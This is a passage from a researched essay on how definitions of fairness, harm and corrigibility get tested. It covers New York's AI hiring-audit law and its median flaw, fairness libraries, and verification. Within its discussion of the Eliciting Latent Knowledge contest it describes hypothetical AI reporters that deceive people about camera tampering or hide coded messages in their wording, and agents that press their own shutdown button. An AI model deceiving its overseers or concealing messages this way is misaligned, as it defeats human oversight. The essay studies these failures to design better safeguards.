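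Holistic AI, a London company that audits such software, raised the problem on 20 January 2023. It warned that the measure can be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks. The comment is on the department's page for the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the company, published the full argument in February. They point out that demographic parity for scores requires the groups to have equal pass rates at every possible cut-off, whereas the city's measure uses only one.

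They also tested the measure on 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as the cut-off. Checking each model for sex and ethnicity gave 20 combinations. In 4 of them, the ratio at the real cut-off and the ratio at the median fell on different sides of 0.8 for some group. In 3 of those 4, the real cut-off produced a disparity that the ratio at the median did not show. The flaw therefore occurs in real data as well as in invented examples.

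The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where they expected the median to work well. Many employers select a far smaller share of applicants. In another comment on the second draft, NYU Langone Health wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 per post. If an employer's software passes only the top few per cent, a measure of who scores above the median may be a poor guide to who gets an interview.

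The department published its final rule in April 2023 and began to enforce it on 5 July. It had changed several details in response to comments on the second draft, but it kept the median. One change addressed complaints about tiny samples by letting auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department had therefore received a written warning about the flaw before it adopted the definition, and an analysis with real data had already been published.

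### The case for a measure that needs no outcomes

The impact ratio is more practical than most of the criteria in the COMPAS dispute because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. To check equalised odds, an auditor would also have to know which applicants would have done the job well, and an employer never finds this out about the people it rejects. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, say they understand the city's choice because of these data requirements, though they call the ratio "both limited and misleading" as a test of fairness. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits under the law as well as more extensive ones.

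A useless tool can pass a test that ignores outcomes. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity also sold audits, made this point in a comment on the first draft. Software that approves applicants at random treats every group alike but doesn't help anyone find a good employee.

O'Sullivan also described how combining jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for nursing jobs, and the software passes half of each group. Another 200 men and 200 women apply for engineering jobs, where it passes 30% of the men and 15% of the women, so the women's impact ratio in engineering is 0.5. Across both jobs, 560 of 1,200 men and 530 of 1,200 women pass, so the ratio is 0.95. The final rule allows auditors to combine data even from different employers.

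Data on applicants' race and sex also proved difficult to collect. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by calculating the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had. If a group has n known members, of whom a passed, and x more people have no recorded group, the group's true rate is between a/(n + x) and (a + x)/(n + x). An example in the city's final rule has 390 black applicants, of whom 170 pass, and 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. The published ratio is 0.84. If all 250 were black, the ratio would fall to 0.51 if none of them passed and rise to 1.27 if all of them did.

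By this calculation, the true value could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

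Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this test, and two firms with identical software can reach different answers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, was exempt or used no such software.

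Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, which could help somebody sue them under federal law. This may be why the early audits looked so good. The students found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8.

The two findings are compatible, even though 53% of the audits in the larger collection contain at least one ratio below 0.8. The early reports contained about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% were low, there would be about one per report. Whether hiring software seems to have a problem therefore depends partly on whether people count the low ratios or the audits that contain them.

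Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The rule permits "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the audit reports used such data. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will give every large group a ratio close to 1, whatever the software does to real people. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. This usually happened because the formula left room for auditors to disagree about which groups could serve as the comparison.

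Vendors and journalists then described the results in much broader terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening, although the published audit didn't show how many people were in each group. News outlets had reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and sexual bias.

Enforcement was weak for at least two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate,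 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law still led some employers to stop using such tools, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is unknown whether this helped applicants, because no law requires an audit of the people who read applications instead. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

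The federal basis of the ratio is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The department objects that the guidelines create liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards racial proportions. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines. If the commission withdraws the guidelines that the ratio comes from, New York's auditors could still have to calculate it.

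### Fairness metrics in software

Programmers can adopt a fairness definition by installing a library, without any law requiring it. AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, calculates the difference and ratio between two groups' selection rates, the difference in their true positive rates, and an average of the differences in true and false positive rates. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, offers demographic parity and equalised odds, each as a difference or a ratio. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that both libraries mainly compare groups and leave users to put together an audit themselves.

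The library puts these metrics side by side, which makes them all easy to calculate, but there may be no tool that can satisfy them all. Suppose a tool passes 80% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones in each of two groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are good applicants, the tool passes 50% of the first group and 38% of the second. The impact ratio is then 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule because it is below 0.8.

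The software library AI Fairness 360 uses the name "disparate impact" for the ratio of selection rates. In American employment law, a disparity has been only the first step in a disparate-impact case. The employer could reply that its practice served a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. In 2022 Elizabeth Watkins and colleagues criticised computer scientists for turning one part of this law into a metric, and fairness libraries for building that metric into code. Someone who learns the term from the library may think a ratio of 0.79 settles the legal question.

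Studies suggest that practitioners have more trouble getting data and applying fairness tools than with the formulas themselves. In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published interviews with 35 people who worked on machine learning products and a survey of 267. Many teams lacked the data on individuals' race or sex that a group metric requires, and missing data was also what went wrong in New York. In a 2022 study, Wesley Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try to use fairness libraries and found that they needed more help applying the tools to their own products. These studies are good evidence of what practitioners struggle with, but they don't measure how many products depend on a library's metrics.

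### Why the definitions spread

One explanation is the "portability trap" that Andrew Selbst and colleagues described in 2019, in which computer scientists value solutions that work in many settings, and so leave out what is particular to each one. The same code can compute a ratio of selection rates for loans, bail or job interviews. Selbst and colleagues made a conceptual argument and didn't measure how often this happens, but New York's first rule for scores is a clear example. The department took a formula that worked for yes-or-no decisions and applied it to scores, where an average no longer describes the results.

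Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) give another example, from their own work. *AgentFairBench* tests whether AI agents treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage, using two metrics from a study of call-centre software. One of these, the "mean absolute score difference", is actually the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups. In an early draft, they divided this gap by the difference between two runs of the same model, got about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so most of the apparent bias was noise. They caught the mistake before publication and warn that any benchmark making the same comparison has the same error.

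Sometimes a term spreads without its formal definition. Morla and colleagues call their test "counterfactual" because they change only the name on an application. They state that this is not the causal definition of Kusner and colleagues, and they don't claim its guarantees. Barach also uses the word for a method without a causal model. Continued use of the word is therefore poor evidence that people have ignored a flaw in the causal definition.

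Demand for a number is another explanation, and New York provides direct evidence for it. Once the law required impact ratios, auditors began to sell them. One of the most common suppliers was Holistic AI, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The company had already told the city that its measure for scores was flawed, but employers have to report the figure that the rule requires, whatever the auditor thinks of it. Legal demand still spread the ratio less widely than one might expect, since 95% of the employers in the 2024 study had no visible audit.

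Researchers may also favour a fixed definition because it is easy to build papers on. A new method that satisfies demographic parity while losing less accuracy is a clear contribution, but asking whether demographic parity is the right goal may not produce a result. The methods published after 2012 fit this explanation, as does Adam Shimi's account of settling too early on a definition of goal-directedness, but both are only anecdotal evidence. The same incentive could also speed up the discovery of flaws, because flaws lead to papers too, such as the many repairs to utility indifference and k-anonymity.

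The best figures come from a 2011 study by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, who compared seven prominent marine science papers with their published rebuttals. Other researchers had cited the original papers 17 times as often as the rebuttals, which had no visible effect on the originals' annual citations. This is evidence of criticism failing to reach readers, but the sample is small, and rebuttals in marine science usually dispute an empirical finding rather than a definition.

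The risk that readers miss a rebuttal because it appeared in a separate paper applies to only some of these definitions. The original papers on the shutdown button and the grid-world penalties described the flaws, so anyone who opened them could have found the flaws there. The risk is more relevant to counterfactual fairness and k-anonymity, whose best-known counterexamples appeared in later papers by other people. Even for these two, citation counts would need careful interpretation, because a researcher may have good reason not to cite a disputed rebuttal such as Rosenblatt and Witter's.

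The strongest explanation for the spread of the impact ratio may be that employers already have most of the data needed to calculate it. They know whom they selected, and many of them ask applicants for their race and sex. A regulator who rejected every measure with a known flaw would also have had nothing to put in the rule. But this doesn't explain why the rule uses the median, since an auditor with the same scores could have calculated the ratio at the employer's own cut-off.

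## Tests that could have found the flaws earlier

Simple arithmetic on twenty invented applicants reveals the flaw in New York's median rule, and many of the other flaws take little more work to find. Seven practices would have exposed most of the flaws. The people who proposed the definitions used some of these practices themselves.

### Seven practices

Anyone who proposes several conditions can check whether a single case meets them all by writing each condition as an equation and solving the equations for two groups that differ. For example, a tool that labels people high or low risk has four free numbers, a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each group. Requiring both rates and the positive predictive value to be equal across groups adds three equations. If the base rates differ, the only solutions are tools that never flag anyone wrongly or flag only people who will not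 reoffend. Counting equations and unknowns would not reveal this restriction. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova published their versions of this check within five months of ProPublica's article. Soares and colleagues checked their five shutdown desiderata in the same way and reported that two of them are in tension.

It also helps to try policies that ignore the facts of the case, such as refusing everybody, drawing lots or doing nothing. If one of these satisfies the definition, the definition needs to be paired with a requirement that rewards useful work. Hardt and colleagues tried this with equalised odds and found that a bank that lends to nobody satisfies it. For counterfactual fairness, the lottery example appeared in print five years after the definition. But trying a lottery shows only that the definition permits one. Nilforoshan and colleagues needed a theorem to show that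 in some settings it permits nothing else, so in 2017 this check would have raised the question of whether other policies were possible but would not have answered it.

A tester can negate a proof's assumptions one at a time and look for the smallest case in which the conclusion fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did this for human error in the paper that introduced the off-switch game, and Carey did it a year later for the assumption that the robot's beliefs contain no mistake. The practice matters most when somebody moves a formula to a new setting. Armstrong's 2010 correction assumed that a random event, independent of everything earlier, would trigger the explosives. That assumption fails for a shutdown button because people press it for reasons, and a tester who negated it could quickly have found the counterexample of an agent that builds an arm to press its own button. Negating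 one assumption at a time can still miss a failure that requires two to be false together. Thornley's shutdown theorem has six assumptions, so testing every combination would take 63 tests instead of 6.

One test is to look for the easiest way an optimiser could raise a score, regardless of what the score is for. An agent can collect a reward for rescuing a vase and then put the vase back on the conveyor belt. A vendor could have improved New York's original ratio of averages by adding 50 points to every applicant's score, and a developer can equalise false positive rates by making good predictions worse. Researchers on shutdown and side effects routinely run this test because they study optimisers. Fairness measures need it too, because the companies that build and sell the tools also respond to incentives.

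Two systems that each satisfy a definition may violate it when combined. In the work that criticised demographic parity, Dwork and colleagues proposed their own definition, individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. Suppose two applicants are so alike that their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A screening test that passes one with probability 90% and the other with probability 80% is within that limit, and so is a second, independent test with the same probabilities. If the job requires passing both tests, the chances become 81% and 64%, a gap of 17 points. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that researchers have proved that combining systems does not, in general, preserve individual fairness. Sweeney tested k-anonymity in the same way, by combining two hospital tables.

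Searching older fields is hard because each field uses different terms for the same problem. A researcher has to describe the problem without those terms, for example as two groups, a score, and an outcome that becomes known later. Educational testers had faced this problem, and a search of their journals would have found Darlington's equations of 1971. The two teams that defined harm in 2022 did use older work, testing their formulas on preemption cases from philosophy.

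Researchers can also share a set of cases, so that they test each new proposal against the old difficulties. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is one such set of small puzzles. Krakovna and colleagues took the box puzzle from it, added the sushi and vase worlds, and tested rival penalties alongside their own. They also used the conveyor belt to reject, on paper, a penalty for lost empowerment. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its empowerment might not change, so it would not be penalized for the broken vase.

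However, a test's result can depend on how someone codes the scenario. Krakovna and colleagues and *AI Safety Gridworlds* both use an off-switch world to test whether people can interrupt an agent. In the version Krakovna and colleagues used, the switch ends the game, and some penalties failed because they counted only losses. They note that this pattern does not hold in the *AI Safety Gridworlds* version, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of researchers in the United States, calls for shared collections of safety problems from many contexts, which would make such differences easier to notice.

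| Practice | A flaw it exposes | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Solve all the conditions together | Predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates | Chouldechova, in the month equalised odds appeared |
| Try policies that ignore the case | A lottery is counterfactually fair | Outsiders, five years after the definition |
| Negate one assumption | A robot with a programming error ignores its off switch | Carey, a year after the game |
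| Ask what an optimiser would do | An agent presses its own shutdown button | The authors of the shutdown desiderata, in the same paper |
| Combine two systems that pass | Two 2-anonymous tables identify a patient | Sweeney, four years after the definition |
| Search older fields | Psychologists knew of a similar conflict in 1971 | Hutchinson and Mitchell, three years after the 2016 proofs |
| Run shared cases | The unreachability penalty lets a box get stuck in a corner | Krakovna and colleagues, a year after the puzzle |

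The table makes the practices look better than they are, because anyone who starts from a known flaw can name a check that would have caught it. It also leaves out false alarms and the checks that researchers ran without finding anything. A fairer trial would apply the practices to a recent definition whose flaws nobody has listed.

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines a fairness measure as a function that gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means fair. One of its examples concerns the bias that ProPublica reported in COMPAS, and uses the absolute value of the correlation between being wrongly flagged as high risk and belonging to the protected group. The paper illustrates this with six people, three of them in the protected group. Two people in the protected group and one person outside it will not reoffend.

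Two simple cases cause problems for the measure. If a tool wrongly flags the two people in the protected group and makes no other mistakes, the measure is about 0.71, which is towards the fair end of the scale. If a tool makes no mistakes, the formula divides zero by zero. Mendez and Kampik describe the example as a way to detect bias, so they may have meant high values to be bad. Subtracting the correlation from 1 would fit their convention, but the perfect tool would still have no score. This is a toy example in a paper about a general framework, and a programmer could fix it in minutes. It is also only one trial, which is little evidence of how often such checks succeed.

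### The builder and the breaker

Some researchers make this kind of testing their main method. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which the system ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. He rules out the method if he finds one such story, even an unlikely one. He says this strictness is practical because thinking of one failure is often easier than predicting how a method will behave in practice.

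Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn this into a game between a builder and a breaker. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take such changes into account to get the video right, so the information is somewhere inside it. They want to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer people's questions honestly.

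The builder first proposes a method, such as training the reporter on easy scenes where people know the answers and hoping that it stays honest on hard ones. The breaker then describes a test case, including how the predictor and the people reason. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker replies with a bad reporter that training might produce instead. In the first round, the bad reporter works out what a person watching the video would believe. It gets every easy question right, but when the AI tampers with the camera in a way nobody could notice, it says that the diamond is safe. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible, but needs a new method if that fails.

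The builder next proposes having a person plan the tampering and label the scene, because the planner knows about tricks that an onlooker would miss. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough onlooker, who considers every trick a person might think of. That reporter does as well in training as an honest one, but it will miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

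A breaker wins only with a case in which the reporter understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside for later. A similar rule would have excluded part of the dispute about harm, such as whether a treatment harms patients when it helps fewer of them than the alternative does.

The breaker's stories can fail too. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world in atomic detail, but then realised this was impossible because the computer would be part of the world it was simulating. The objection returned in a weaker form, in which the AI's model of the world is merely unfamiliar to people.

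The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning method had to handle every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families and published a counterexample to each family.

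One family of proposals would reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, since honest answers carry useful information. But a reporter could instead convey that information through a code hidden in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could hide the code in answers about facts nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make this extra assumption, and only honourable mentions to those that the simple code defeated. Another proposal would penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. That fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the correct answer.

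No proposal in these families survived, but the contest produced a public list of obstacles that later proposals have to overcome. Under a rule like ARC's, researchers proposing the new methods for demographic parity in 2013 and 2015 would have had to answer Dwork and colleagues' objections first. People searched less widely than the number of entries suggests, because most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

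Worst-case testing suits a system that might outwit its makers, but it is too strict for an employer's annual audit, because every available measure would fail. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that passes, even for his own problem, at only 25% to 50%. He cites cryptography as an encouraging precedent. Early cryptographers told informal stories about how somebody might learn part of a secret, and precise definitions of security gradually emerged from them. Most definitions of fairness and harm were proposed before anyone searched systematically for such stories.

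### Construct validity

Social scientists can't discard every measure that has a counterexample, so they ask how much evidence supports each one. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends this approach to computer scientists. Researchers can't directly observe a construct, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They have to infer it from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores.

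A measure should be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A measure also needs construct validity, which is evidence that it captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
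|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's leap from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the idea and nothing else? | COMPAS predicts arrests, which include false arrests and miss undetected crimes |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same idea? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal and colleagues got a low score |
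| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | A health programme used the cost of care to measure need, but cost also reflects access to doctors |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit well-supported beliefs about the idea? | Income is a poor guide to the social status of students from wealthy families, who often earn little but are healthy |
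| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

These questions fit New York's law well. Filippi and colleagues in effect tested convergent validity when they compared the ratio at the median with the ratio at a company's real cut-off. But agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that also rely on arrests.

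Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is an "essentially contested" construct, one that people understand in conflicting ways, and that the COMPAS dispute was really about values. They want people to argue openly about whether it matters more that scores mean the same thing for each group or that error rates are equal, because mathematics can hide this choice from the people affected. They seem right about the choice, but part of the dispute was about whether unequal error rates are a sign of unequal treatment at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of one judge applying one threshold is useful evidence on that question, whatever the reader's values.

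Fairness researchers had access to a similar idea in September 2016, the month Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separated the qualities a decision should depend on from the data people observe. They showed that different fairness methods need different assumptions about how the two are linked, and asked researchers to state those assumptions.

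*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to its own measure of gender bias in ranking algorithms, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other systems' answers. The framework has no pass mark, because validity is a matter of degree. It also gives little help in inventing test cases. For example, a researcher could check the 2015 shutdown formula against all seven aspects of validity without thinking of the case with the coin and the mechanical arm.

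### What machines can check

Computers can run some of these tests. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof. A model checker examines every state that a finite model can reach and returns a path to any state that breaks a given rule. Other programs search for combinations of conditions that cannot hold together. In 2011 Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss gave such a program 20 principles for extending a ranking of single options to a ranking of sets of options. It found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new. Lists of fairness criteria and shutdown desiderata seem well suited to the same technique.

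As of December 2026, however, there seems to be no published case of a proof assistant, a model checker or an AI system finding a flaw in a definition of fairness, corrigibility, low impact or harm. Researchers have mostly used verification to check programs against an existing definition. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes how to prove that a decision-making program is fair or unfair "under some definition of fairness". Mendez and Kampik wrote their framework in a programming language whose code Lean can verify. For their COMPAS example, Lean could confirm that the code calculates the correlation correctly, but it would not flag a biased tool's score of 0.71 as a problem.

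Checking a proof does not test whether a condition matches the concept it is named after, as with the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies. If somebody defined a fair bank as one that approves every group at the same rate, Lean would accept a proof that a bank refusing everybody is fair. A machine check of Nayebi's theorems would likewise remove doubts about the algebra, but it would not establish that his five scores capture what people want from a corrigible assistant.

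A definition's name can still impress people. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* gives the hypothetical example of a company telling a judge that "we have mathematically proven it is fair". The claim could be true under one standard definition of fairness and false under two others, and a judge who doesn't know this has no reason to ask which definition the company used.

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026), a paper on machine learning theory, lists in its appendix the axioms behind its Lean proofs and the places where the formal versions differ from the text. For example, the formal version of one result shows only that a learning method with certain properties exists, while the proof in the text constructs a particular one. A paper that defines fairness could usefully include a similar list of where its formula departs from the everyday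 idea.

A counterexample from an AI system is useful only if people can check it. Cryptographers agree on what counts as breaking a signature scheme, so they can check a proposed attack. People can also check answers to some questions about definitions, such as whether several conditions conflict or whether a definition permits only lotteries, and an AI system could look for those answers now. But suppose the question is whether Alice harmed Bob by keeping a golf club that would have deterred his robber. An AI could invent thousands of such cases, but people would still have to judge them. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is similarly more optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal methods can check than about automating conceptual work. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically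 have no exact mathematical form.

### Too many cases, and too few definitions

Even a diligent person can test a definition on only a few of the possible cases. In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues argued that philosophers studying causation judge definitions by their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible examples, and that examples with more causes produce new puzzles. The number of possible examples grows extremely fast as causes are added. If an effect either happens or doesn't, and depends on n causes that are each present or absent, there are 2^(2^n) possible rules linking them. That makes 16 rules for two causes, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. Many of these are the same rule with the causes renamed, but far too many remain to examine by hand.

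Beckers and colleagues' account of harm relies on a definition of causation that has been repaired repeatedly, which supports this worry. Passing a list of well-known examples is therefore weak evidence for a definition. A proof that covers every case is better evidence when one is available, as it is for the rule for adding up privacy losses.

A definition's defenders can also protect it from counterexamples by refusing to count them, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos called "monster-barring". In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), he imagines a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One pupil defends the formula by declaring that the hollow cube is not a proper solid. Lakatos thought it more useful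 to find which step of the proof fails for the counterexample and make that step an explicit condition of the theorem.

"The Off-Switch Game" follows Lakatos's recommendation by stating the human's rationality as a condition of the result and examining what happens without it. It is much closer to monster-barring to change the default in a definition of harm after each awkward case until the definition gives the right verdict. Silva's reply that counterfactual fairness is for predictions and not for decisions falls between the two, because the limit it gives is principled but became explicit only after the lottery theorem.

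Too much caution can also do harm. A hospital that rejected k-anonymity in 1998 because group members might share a diagnosis could have deleted only the names, which protects patients less, or published no data for researchers to use. People can also give up too much when they learn of a flaw. Bell and colleagues write that after the impossibility proofs of 2016, researchers and practitioners often built their audits around a single fairness metric, although the proofs rule out only exact equality. Dai and Xiao's proposal to keep several conflicting metrics is partly a response to the same problem.

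A definition deserves more testing if it will be hard to change later. A researcher can correct a formula in the next version of a paper, but a city has to go through another round of drafts and public comments to change a rule. However, New York received its warning about the median while it was still revising the rule.
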